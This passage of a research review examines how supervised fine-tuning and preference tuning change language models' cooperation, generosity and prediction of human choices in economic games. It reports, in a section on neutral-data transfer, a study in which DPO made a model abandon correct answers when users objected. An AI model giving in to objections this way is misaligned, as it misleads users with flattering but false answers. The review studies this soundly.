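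Extending the visible history from 2 to 40 rounds lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 after SFT and 11 after preference tuning. These averages cover the trust game and the first five games in the table. The longer history lowered cooperation in all seven lineages at both tuned stages, but in only two of the base models. Most of the difference between the base and preference-tuned models was present after SFT, although seven lineages are a small sample. By the standard formula, the 95% interval for the difference in this effect between the SFT and base models runs from about −13.7 to −0.2 points, which only just excludes zero. The interval for the further change after SFT runs from about −6.9 to +1.2.

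The effect of the last training step also depended on whether the game was repeated. In single decisions, the preference-tuned models were more cooperative than the SFT models, contributing 9 points more in the public goods game and volunteering 3 points more in the volunteer's dilemma. Over 200 rounds with a long history, they were less cooperative, contributing 1 point less and volunteering 7 points less.

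Because each checkpoint played against copies of itself, a less cooperative model also faced less cooperative partners. The researchers therefore gave SFT and preference-tuned models the same records from earlier public goods games. When the game could continue, seeing the records lowered contributions by 16 points after SFT and 22 after preference tuning. When the prompt announced a final round, it lowered them by 16 and 12 points. A selfish player has no reason to care about the past in a final round, so the models seem to have been reacting to how others had behaved, not just planning ahead. The results varied so much between lineages that the apparent difference between SFT and preference tuning may be due to chance.

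### Were the base models playing the games?

In the donation game, base models cooperated about 54% of the time, no matter how much good a donation did. Random answers could produce this pattern, but the results for individual lineages are more complicated. The table gives each base model's average cooperation with 40 rounds visible, followed by the change in cooperation when the visible history grew from 2 to 40 rounds.

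| Lineage | Donation, base | Assurance, base | Traveler's claim, base | History effect, base | History effect, SFT | History effect, preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 2% | 96% | 86 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 1% | 100% | 58 | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 99% | 4 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | 96% | 99% | 32 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| Tülu 3 | 89% | 99% | 27 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
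| InternLM2 | 42% | 41% | 36 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Zephyr | 48% | 73% | 32 | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |

The base models of OLMo and Nemotron-Cascade clearly responded to the rules. They almost never donated, since donating always lowers the donor's payoff in that round, and almost always joined the assurance project, which is profitable if others join too. OLMo's base model also volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering reduced its payoff a little and 30% when it reduced it a lot, a larger difference than in either of its tuned versions.

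SmolLM2's base model probably chose its answers regardless of the game. It cooperated more than 99% of the time in each of the first five games, but made almost the lowest possible claims in the traveler's dilemma. In *The Memory Curse*, A0 was the label for contributing to the public good, and A3 was the label for the highest claim in the traveler's dilemma. If *Coopshift* used similar labels, a model that always answered A0 would produce this pattern. The base models of DeepSeekMath and Tülu may have had a weaker version of the same bias. Swapping the labels would be a simple way to check.

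SFT lowered cooperation in the donation game by about 40 points on average, but SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu account for roughly 90% of that fall. In the two lineages whose base models clearly followed the rules, whether tuning raised or lowered cooperation depended on the game. Nemotron-Cascade's contributions to the public good rose from 16% to 53% after SFT and then fell to 41% after preference tuning, while OLMo's went from 10% to 7% and then to 13%. Both lineages volunteered less and joined the assurance project less after tuning.

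The evidence on the memory curse is stronger. In both OLMo and Nemotron-Cascade, a long history reduced cooperation more at both tuned stages than in the base model. SmolLM2's zero shows only that its tuned versions react to something its base model ignored, because a model that always gives the same answer can't react to a longer history. Liu's team also point out that the base models of InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade became less cooperative as the history grew, so they weren't answering purely at random. InternLM2's base model is still hard to interpret, because it cooperated about 40% of the time in both the donation and assurance games. It may have been continuing the pattern of moves in the record, as a text predictor would. Tuning made InternLM2's fall in cooperation smaller.

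These models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A larger base model might follow the rules more reliably, which would make the comparison with its tuned versions more informative.

### The three-player trust game

The trust game in *Coopshift* has one investor and two trustees. The investor either keeps 10 points, in which case the trustees get nothing, or invests all of them. Investing gives each trustee $5m$ points, where the multiplier $m$ is 2, 3 or 4. Each trustee then either keeps everything or returns $5(1+s)$, where $s$ ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If $m=3$ and $s=0.4$, each trustee receives 15 and can return 7. The investor ends up with 14 if both return the money, 7 if one does and 0 if neither does.

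The investor therefore gains only if both trustees return the money. If each does so with probability $q$, investing pays on average when

$$q > \frac{1}{1+s},$$

which is 83% for the smallest $s$ and 56% for the largest. This takes far more confidence than sending a few dollars to one stranger, and the investor can't start with a small amount.

All three players choose at the same time, and the trustees state what they would do if the investor invested. The cooperation rate counts the three players equally, so two thirds of it measures repayment and one third measures trust. A rate of 33% could mean that the investor always invests and neither trustee ever returns anything, or that the investor never invests and one of the two trustees always promises to repay, which costs that trustee nothing because the investor keeps the money.

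For Nemotron-Cascade, the researchers report average cooperation with and without the trust game, so the trust figures can be found by subtraction. They also tested four later checkpoints, each after a further round of reinforcement learning.

| Nemotron-Cascade checkpoint | Single decision | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70% | 96% | 97% |
| SFT | 34% | 62% | 48% |
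| RLHF | 24% | 60% | 39% |
| Instruction-following training | 61% | 83% | 70% |
| Mathematics training | 51% | 88% | 74% |
| Coding training | 53% | 75% | 66% |
| Software-engineering training | 50% | 78% | 66% |

This is the most direct evidence on how tuning affects play in a trust game, and it comes from a base model that clearly responded to the rules of other games. Cooperation fell by about half between the base and SFT checkpoints, both in single decisions and with a long history, and RLHF lowered it further. Training the model to follow explicit instructions about its answers then restored much of the lost cooperation, but the final checkpoint still cooperated much less than the base model. The long history lowered cooperation at every tuned stage but not in the base model.

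One lineage is too few to generalize from, and the other trust game results are less clear. Across all seven lineages, preference-tuned models cooperated 4 points less than SFT models in single decisions and about equally in repeated play. The standard deviations between lineages were 8 and 13 points, respectively, so neither result shows a consistent effect of preference tuning beyond SFT.

In a separate test, the researchers gave all the checkpoints the same invented histories and said either that this was the final round or that another round was very likely. A selfish trustee might repay to encourage future investment, but has no reason to repay in a final round. Cooperation in the trust game was almost the same in both cases, at 74% in the final round and 75% when the game could continue. The models could react to this information, because in the common-pool game the prospect of another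 round raised cooperation by 15 points on average, and by 25 points in the preference-tuned models. Their willingness to invest and repay in this test therefore doesn't seem to depend much on future gains. It may reflect altruism, or just a habit of picking the option that sounds more cooperative.

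## Does tuning make models kinder, or only more uniform?

Preference tuning can raise a model's average gift by making selfish gifts rarer, even if every amount it gives is one it gave before. This also makes the model's answers more alike. But tuning can make answers more alike without making them more generous, so researchers have to measure generosity and uniformity separately.

### How a reward changes the gifts

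RLHF balances the reward $r(x)$ for an answer $x$ against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With $\pi_0(x)$ and $\pi(x)$ as the answer's probabilities before and after this training, it tries to maximize

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a penalty that is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, as $\tau$ did in the DPO formula.

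At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another no longer helps. This means that $r(x) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$ has the same value for every answer, and solving for $\pi(x)$ gives

$$\pi(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as an update of prior beliefs, with the old probabilities as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

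Suppose a model dividing $100 gives $0, $25 or $50, the reward rises with the gift, and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Gift | Probability before | Reward | $e^{r/\lambda}$ | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| $25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.17 |
| $50 | 0.40 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.74 |

After tuning, the average gift rises from about $26 to $41, and the standard deviation falls from about $22 to $16. The model still never gives more than half, and the untuned model already gave half 40% of the time. If we think of the untuned model as predicting many different writers, tuning has removed most of the selfish ones without making any of the others more generous. This is still a real change in behavior, because the recipient gets about $15 more on average.

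The example simplifies what developers do. Its rewards stand for the scores that a reward model trained on other kinds of answers would assign to the gifts. The formula also describes the best possible result of training, which a real run may not reach.

Without the penalty, the model does best by giving $50 every time. The penalty leaves some probability on every gift the starting model could make, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves, but that probability can be tiny. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the model in the example would keep everything about 4 times in 100,000, too rarely for an ordinary experiment to detect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore argues that the penalty only opposes the collapse and that developers have to tune it carefully.

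Tuning can also remove the judges' disagreement from the model's answers. Suppose 70% of judges prefer an answer that splits the money equally and 30% prefer one that keeps it all. The reward model then scores the equal split higher by $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. If both answers were equally likely before training, training gives the equal split a probability of 70% for $\lambda = 1$, 84% for $\lambda = 0.5$ and 99.98% for $\lambda = 0.1$. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this effect for RLHF and DPO and concludes that both methods vastly overrepresent the majority's preference. This effect could explain why GPT-4o gives $50 every time.

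### Uniform and selfish, or varied and kind

Training can also strengthen whatever a model already does most often, regardless of what judges like. We can represent this simply by cubing each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The table applies this sharpening and the rewards from the previous example to a model that most often gives nothing.

| | $0 | $25 | $50 | Average gift |
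|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | $21 |
| After sharpening | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.20 | $13 |
| After rewards, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.66 | $38 |

Both trained models give their most common amount about two thirds of the time, so they are about equally predictable. But one gives $13 on average and the other gives $38.

A model can also become kinder and more varied at the same time. If it starts with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the same rewards change them to about 0.69, 0.15 and 0.17. The average gift rises from about $3 to $12, and the gifts vary more because the rewards raise the probability of answers that used to be rare.

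A dictator experiment would therefore be most informative for lineages whose base model usually keeps the money. If tuning made such a model share, sharpening couldn't explain the change. Either sharpening or rewards for generosity could raise the average gift of a base model that already gave half more often than any other amount.

### How much variety do tuned models lose?

Most measurements of lost variety come from writing, coding and reasoning tasks, not from money games. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites an estimate by Yang and Holtzman that the number of plausible next steps at each point in a text falls from about 12 in base models to 1.2 in aligned ones. It also cites West and Potts, who found that base models are better at generating random numbers and playing games that reward unpredictability, while their aligned versions settle on a few biased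 answers.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 checkpoints of OLMo 3, all trained from the same base model with 7 billion weights. The Think models learned from reasoning examples written by two other models, and the Instruct models from a broader mix of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

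| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both the Think and Instruct lines, SFT removed more variety than preference tuning did. DPO reduced variety much more in the Instruct line, which had more left after SFT. The 38% loss for Instruct is a net figure, because that line's SFT started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint and recovered some of the variety that checkpoint had lost.

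Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, about 83% of the fall in variety remained on a test of following explicit instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming exercises. Some of a base model's variety in money games may also come from misreading the rules.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) also found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that answers were already very similar after SFT and became only slightly more so after DPO and reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics such as time and hope. When that metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, the comparison appeared in 48 to 92% of its new metaphors. When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison appeared in 1 to 12%. The model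 never used odd food comparisons, such as time as a sandwich, after training on a single example, but five to seven copies of the time example were enough for it to do so.

This looks much more like sharpening an existing preference than learning a new one. If money games work the same way, a few examples of equal splits in the fine-tuning data could turn a model that often shares into one that nearly always does, but would do little to change a model that hardly ever shares. This is only an analogy, because choosing a metaphor, unlike sharing money, doesn't involve giving anything up.

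Tuning doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and dataset, answers can be more varied than the target data or less, and that further fine-tuning can correct both problems.

The loss of variety matters most when researchers use a model to stand in for a population. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu found that alignment reduces the conceptual diversity of simulated populations. *SimBench* (2025), which compares models' answers with the distribution of human answers, found that base models are generally more accurate on questions where people disagree, and instruction-tuned models on questions where people agree. People clearly differ in how much they give in the dictator game, and a model that always gives half would match only about a quarter of the choices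 in Capraro's 41 studies.

### Do tuned models predict people worse?

The largest comparison of base and tuned models in games is about predicting people. Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models from 23 families on 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of repeated games:

- In bargaining, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value with each round.
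- In persuasion, a buyer decided over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller's claims about a product.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchanged price offers.
- In the matrix games, players made 10 simultaneous choices in a prisoner's dilemma or in a game where they wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes.

At each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules, the person's role and the history so far, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the decision tokens. They then calculated how closely those probabilities correlated with what people had done, and counted the model with the higher correlation as the winner of the comparison.

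| Games | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| All four | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons with tuned models in repeated games. They still won about five times as often as the tuned models when both got plain text or both got the tuned model's chat template, so prompt format doesn't explain the result. But the comparisons aren't independent, because many of the models are closely related, and Qwen models account for 97 of the 235.

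In bargaining, tuned models' predictions were often negatively correlated with people's decisions. The correlation was 0.35 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and −0.36 for its tuned version. The tuned model therefore tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people refused than when they accepted.

Shapira's team attribute the base models' advantage to the reward formula, which takes probability away from behavior such as retaliation that judges wouldn't endorse. But a general reward for accepting offers couldn't produce a negative correlation. For a choice between accepting and rejecting, the formula gives

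$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{accept})}{\pi(\text{reject})} = \log\frac{\pi_0(\text{accept})}{\pi_0(\text{reject})} + \frac{r(\text{accept})-r(\text{reject})}{\lambda}.$$

If the difference in reward is the same in every situation, the acceptance probabilities all rise but stay in the same order. For example, 40%, 50% and 60% might become 83%, 88% and 92%. Training can reverse the order only by changing how the model responds to particular offers or histories. Llama's result therefore suggests more than a general tendency to agree or a loss of variety.

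But in the first round, before the players had any history, tuned models won more often. They won 61 to 32 in bargaining, where the first round is most like an ultimatum game. They also won 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though those margins could easily be due to chance. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuned models predict people well in simple, isolated decisions and badly once reciprocity and retaliation matter.

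The 57-to-14 result for one-shot matrix games supports that conclusion, but it needs checking. It comes from 2,416 games with about 93,000 human decisions, and tuned models won in all 12 types of game. But the paper's appendix lists correlations of only −0.13 to 0.16 for these games, for both base and tuned models. For the repeated games, the researchers excluded any pair in which neither model reached 0.3. If the appendix figures are right, none of the one-shot pairs would meet that threshold, although the paper counts 71 pairs as valid.

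These results don't show how a model would play for itself. Under the standard prompt, the model fills in a player's decision, so a tuned model might enter its own choice instead of predicting the player's. But in bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 to 3 when explicitly prompted to predict what a participant had decided, compared with 101 to 5 under the standard prompt. Confusion about the task therefore doesn't seem to explain their advantage.

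### What "normative" means here

Shapira and colleagues say that tuning makes models "normative", meaning that their predictions follow how people should act instead of how they do act. The term combines two standards that often conflict. One is behavior that human judges approve of, which the researchers describe as cooperative, fair and socially appropriate. The other is Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

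The researchers measured only closeness to Nash equilibrium. In the one-shot matrix games, tuned models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models. People's choices correlated with it at 0.62, so moving towards the equilibrium could improve predictions of those choices without changing how much weight a model gives to fairness.

These calculations assume that each player cares only about their own payoff, so a dictator in equilibrium gives nothing. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone earns $5 and leaves the other with nothing. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both defect. A model that moves closer to this equilibrium is predicting more selfish behavior.

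In a "harmony" game, equilibrium and cooperation coincide because cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. A selfish player and a generous one therefore make the same choice. Tuned models won by similar margins in the harmony games (59 to 12) and the dilemmas (57 to 14). An average correlation across such different games can't show whether tuning made the predictions fairer. In *Coopshift*, tuned models cooperated less than base models in most of the repeated games. That might fit a move towards equilibrium, but the experiment measured the models' own play rather than their predictions.

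### Human choices beyond economic games

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned models on a much wider range of behavior. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments on topics such as memory, learning, language, risk and moral judgment. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session. They evaluated Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on transcripts from participants they had set aside for testing.

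The researchers scored each model's prediction of a human response as $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that response, so lower scores are better. They then divided the average difference in score between a base model and its tuned version by the standard deviation to get an effect size, Cohen's $d$. Tuned models predicted people worse, with average effects of 0.11 after instruction tuning, 0.14 after training for reasoning and 0.07 after training to process images. These are all below 0.2, which is conventionally considered a small effect, but their direction was very consistent. The effect of instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

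Overconfidence worsens this score, so lost variety alone could make a tuned model look worse. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 60% has an average score of 0.67, while one that gives it 95% has a worse score of 1.23. Both models rate A as more likely, so their top choices are correct equally often. Binz and colleagues therefore also compared how often the models' top choices were correct in experiments with a fixed set of options. Tuned models did worse on this measure too, so post-training must have changed which choice they rated most likely, as well as how confident they were.

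The study contains little about altruism or fairness in particular. It lists seven of its newly added experiments as economic games, including a public goods game and repeated two-player games, but none as a dictator, ultimatum or trust game. Binz and colleagues report that post-training made predictions worse in every domain, with the largest effects in reasoning and the psychology of language. They give no separate figure for economic games in the text.

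Those results appear to conflict with Shapira's on isolated decisions. Psych-201 includes the same collection of one-shot matrix games and many choices between lotteries, and Shapira's team found that tuned models predicted both kinds of choice better. But the result for the one-shot games could differ from Binz's average for economic games. The transcripts also include each person's earlier choices in the session, so even one-shot games come with a history, and base models predicted better in Shapira's experiments when there was a history. The two teams also scored predictions differently, one by the probability the model gave to each person's choice and the other by correlation with the share of people who chose each option. Scoring the same one-shot games by both methods, with and without the earlier choices, would show whether the findings disagree.

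Further training can make a model better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices from an earlier version of the dataset. It predicted people better than its base model, even in experiments that weren't part of its training, with an average effect of 0.28. Centaur's training rewarded it for matching what people had chosen, including selfish choices, whereas preference tuning rewards the answers that judges like best.

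## Which part of post-training causes the shift?

Developers mostly use preference tuning to make a model more helpful and harmless, usually after supervised fine-tuning has taught it to write like an assistant. Helpfulness, harmlessness and the assistant's voice could each change how a model divides money, and their effects would differ across the three games. Researchers don't seem to have tested these effects separately in any money game. In the closest experiments, they either trained models for separate goals but measured something else, or directly changed how models played by using training that isn't part of ordinary preference tuning.

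### What each explanation predicts

Harmlessness training should reduce taking and exploitation. A trustee who keeps the whole tripled transfer leaves the sender poorer than if they had sent nothing, so a harmless trustee should return at least a third, the share at which the sender breaks even. Rejecting an offer costs the proposer money, so a harmless responder should accept lower offers. The effect on dictator giving is harder to predict because it depends on whether leaving a stranger with nothing counts as harm.

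A dictator game with an option to take can separate avoiding harm from helping. Suppose the dictator starts with $10 and the partner with $5, and the dictator transfers $t$ dollars, where a negative $t$ means taking. A player who ignores the partner's payoff but loses $h$ for every dollar taken has the utility

$$u = 10 - t - h\,\max(-t,\,0).$$

If $h$ is above 1, this player neither takes nor gives. An altruist takes all $5 if $w$ is below 1 and gives everything if $w$ is above 1. An inequity-averse player with $\beta$ above one half gives $2.50. In the ordinary dictator game, the player who only avoids taking would give nothing and look selfish.

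The expected effect of helpfulness training depends on whom the model learns to serve. If it learns to put the other player first, $w$ rises. The model could then give away more than half, and it would accept even $0 in the ultimatum game and send and return more in the trust game. If it learns to serve the user, its play depends on who the user is. For a user who owns the money and wants as much of it as possible, the model would keep everything as dictator, accept any positive offer in the ultimatum game, and return nothing in a single-round trust game.

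Supervised fine-tuning could change how the model plays before preference training begins. The model learns from demonstrations to continue a text as a polite, even-handed assistant would. If such an assistant would normally suggest an equal split, the model will too. This explanation predicts that offers move towards half by the SFT checkpoint and change little afterwards. It doesn't clearly predict the acceptance threshold, since a polite assistant might accept a low offer graciously or insist on fair treatment.

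| What training teaches | Dictator giving | Acceptance threshold | Amount sent | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harming anyone | Fewer gifts of nothing, if that counts as harm | Falls | No clear change | Rises to at least a third |
| Put the other player first | Rises, possibly past half | Falls to $0 | Rises | Rises, possibly past half |
| Serve a user who owns the money | Falls to nothing | Falls to the smallest positive offer | All or nothing, depending on the expected return | Falls to nothing |
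| Write like an assistant | Moves to half | No clear prediction | Moves to half | Moves to half |

Three of the four explanations predict a lower acceptance threshold, so a tuned model's readiness to accept small offers is weak evidence of its cause. Gifts above half would be more informative, as would a change in play when the user switches roles. The checkpoint at which a change appears is also useful evidence. In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues found that most of the extra sensitivity to a long history was already present after SFT. This fits the last row better than the others, although the finding concerns repeated play.

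### Tuning for one goal at a time

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, came closest to separating the goals. They fine-tuned three copies of one Mistral model, one each for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, on about 60 examples per goal, and a fourth copy on all 180. Each example paired a good answer with a bad one, and they held back a quarter of the examples for testing. Before tuning, the model chose the good answer 47 to 56% of the time, about chance. The tuned copies chose it at least 95% of the time, after rounding.

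The researchers then asked each copy 100 times how much of $10 it would put into a gamble with equal odds of doubling the stake or losing it. The untuned model invested $6.98 on average. The harmless copy invested exactly $5 every time, the helpful copy $4.98 on average and the honest copy somewhat less. The copy trained on everything invested $1.82.

Training for harmlessness and training for helpfulness therefore had almost the same effect. This similarity is surprising if the content of the examples caused the effect, because Ouyang and colleagues found that only the harmlessness questions dealt with risk. A simpler possible explanation is that a few dozen well-behaved answers on any subject teach a model to answer moderately, and $5 is the most moderate answer to a question about $10. The experiment did not include a copy trained on 60 neutral examples, such as questions about geography,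 which would have tested this explanation. The copy with the lowest investments also had three times as many training examples as the others, so the amount of training may explain its caution as well as the combination of goals does.

The experiment is also weak evidence about preference tuning in particular. Ouyang's team suggest that the reward function may contain a hidden bias towards safety, but the procedure they describe appears to be supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward function. They also started from a version of Mistral that the company OpenPipe had optimized, rather than from the original base release, so the model may already have gone through some post-training.

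The results matter most for the trust game, where the sender risks money that the trustee may not return. A model that becomes more cautious will send less even if it values the other player's payoff as much as before. Researchers could check this by offering the same model a lottery that matches the trustee's likely returns. If it stakes $3 on the lottery and sends $3 to the trustee, it is holding back because of the risk, and trust in the trustee has little to do with it. Telling the model to take risks may not remove the caution, since the copy trained on all three goals still invested the least when the prompt told it to love risk. A dictator faces no risk, so these results don't predict any change in dictator giving.

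### A social trait from neutral data

Preference tuning can also change how a model treats people when the data contain no examples of the new behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily OLMo 3 gives up a correct answer when a user objects, using 1,000 factual questions that the model had answered correctly and 11 objections of varying force. The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after SFT and in 32% after DPO. Later reinforcement learning on checkable tasks left the rate about the same.

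The researchers searched the DPO data for examples that could have taught this. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs contained more than one exchange, and only 11 involved a user correcting a fact. None of those 11 showed the model wrongly giving in.

Blank and colleagues traced the change to the models that had written the answers. In one half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that DPO favored the small model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

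The DPO formula helps explain this. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that the two writers would produce an answer $y$, with $C$ writing the preferred answers and $R$ the rejected ones. The reward that best predicts the labels is

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

so a trained model that fits it has the probabilities

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

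Anything that $C$ does more often than $R$ becomes more likely, whether or not a judge would approve of it.

Suppose the same thing happened with sharing, and every model either splits the money equally or keeps it all. The model in training splits equally 40% of the time, $C$ 60% and $R$ 30%. With $\lambda = 1$, training raises the model's rate from 40% to 70%, and swapping the labels lowers it to 16% instead. The formula strictly applies only to the kinds of prompt in the training data. But agreement with users changed on prompts that were almost absent from the data, so sharing might change on such prompts too.

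This is an alternative to both the harmlessness and the helpfulness explanations, since a model could become more generous or more selfish merely because of which models wrote its training answers. DPO therefore need not always shift behavior in the same direction. In Tülu 3, whose training answers came from a wider pool of models, agreement with users fell slightly after DPO. When Blank's team retrained it on pairs of answers from the large and small Qwen models, the rate of agreement more than doubled. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are both among the lineages in *Coopshift*, so differences in the source of the answers may also have affected the cooperation results. An easy way to check would be to measure how Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B play the same games.

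The contrast between preferred and rejected answers mattered. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that compare the two kinds of answer produced at least as large an increase as DPO. Across 15 further DPO runs, the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger writers also tended to give in more, so other differences between large and small models may have contributed.

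Giving in to an objection isn't altruism, because the model doesn't give up any money. It would matter more in bargaining, where a partner can complain about an offer, than in a single dictator game, where the recipient never speaks. So the result is evidence that preference tuning can produce a social trait as a by-product, but not that it produces generosity.

### How the order of training matters

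In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 on survey questions that divided two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. The share of examples that gave each group's majority answer ranged from 0 to 100%. They compared SFT alone with four longer sequences that added DPO, reinforcement learning or both in either order. Their reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and rewards those that score better than the rest.

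On questions covered in training, all five sequences exaggerated the mixture in the data. If 70% of the examples took one group's side, the model took that side more than 70% of the time. SFT alone and the sequences ending in DPO exaggerated the most, while those ending in GRPO exaggerated the least. The researchers suggest that a very confident model produces nearly identical samples, which leaves GRPO with little to compare. On questions not covered in training, the model's opinions moved in the same direction but less strongly.

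The sequences also differed in how easily further training could undo a preference. A second round of SFT on an evenly mixed set brought the model back to roughly equal agreement with both groups, whatever its earlier leaning. DPO on an evenly mixed set left the model's leaning nearly unchanged. So if SFT had taught a model to favor equal splits, later DPO on data with no consistent preference about money might preserve that.

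In these experiments, the opinions were added to the data deliberately, and a model gives up nothing by choosing a survey answer. The results still show that SFT alone, without any judge comparing answers, can give a base model a strong leaning. If a small majority of the SFT examples favor sharing, a large majority of the model's answers could too.

Models can also pick up leanings from other models. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained smaller models on the answers of models with known opinions. The tasks contained no opinion questions, but the smaller models still picked up some of those opinions. Many developers use other models to write their SFT examples, so a model could inherit a tendency to share before preference tuning starts.

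### Training that changes play directly

A more direct approach is to train a model on one game and see how it plays another. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to maximize its earnings in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, which earns more against a player who always cooperates. It also became more selfish in the dictator game and in a standard set of choices about dividing money, and it gave more individualistic answers to a questionnaire on narcissism.

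Dictator choices can therefore change without any dictator games in training, which makes a spillover from some other kind of training more plausible. But ordinary preference tuning doesn't reward a model for its own earnings, so we can't infer from this whether training on a judge's preference for helpful or harmless answers makes a model share.

OpenAI researchers found that rewarding beneficial traits in some conversations also improved a model's behavior on other tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including honesty, caution and applying fair standards. The model scored better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than one trained equally long on the usual data, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage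 points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health. Those evaluations covered behavior such as deception and cheating on coding tasks, and a model can score well on them without giving anything away. The training also mixed helpful and harmless traits, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

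Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, give the most detailed numbers. They fine-tuned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 400 worked solutions to prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. One copy, which they call rational, learned from solutions that maximized the player's own payoff. The other, which they call moral, learned from solutions that gave equal weight to that payoff and to what the player would earn if everyone acted the same way.

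All three versions then played a trust game in which the sender either invests or doesn't, and the trustee either shares or keeps everything. GPT-4o invested 97% of the time and shared 95% of the time, compared with 44% and 33% for people. After selfish training, it invested every time but shared only 55% of the time. After moral training, it invested 99% of the time and shared 88% of the time. A purely selfish trustee would never share, so the selfish training only partly carried over to this game.

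In the ultimatum game, the proposer could offer half of 100 points or a fixed smaller amount. If the responder rejected the offer, each player got 10 points. The table shows how often responders accepted each smaller offer.

| Offer | People | GPT-4o | After selfish training | After moral training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 35 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 30 | 96% | 100% | 96% | 66% |
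| 25 | 90% | 100% | 24% | 60% |
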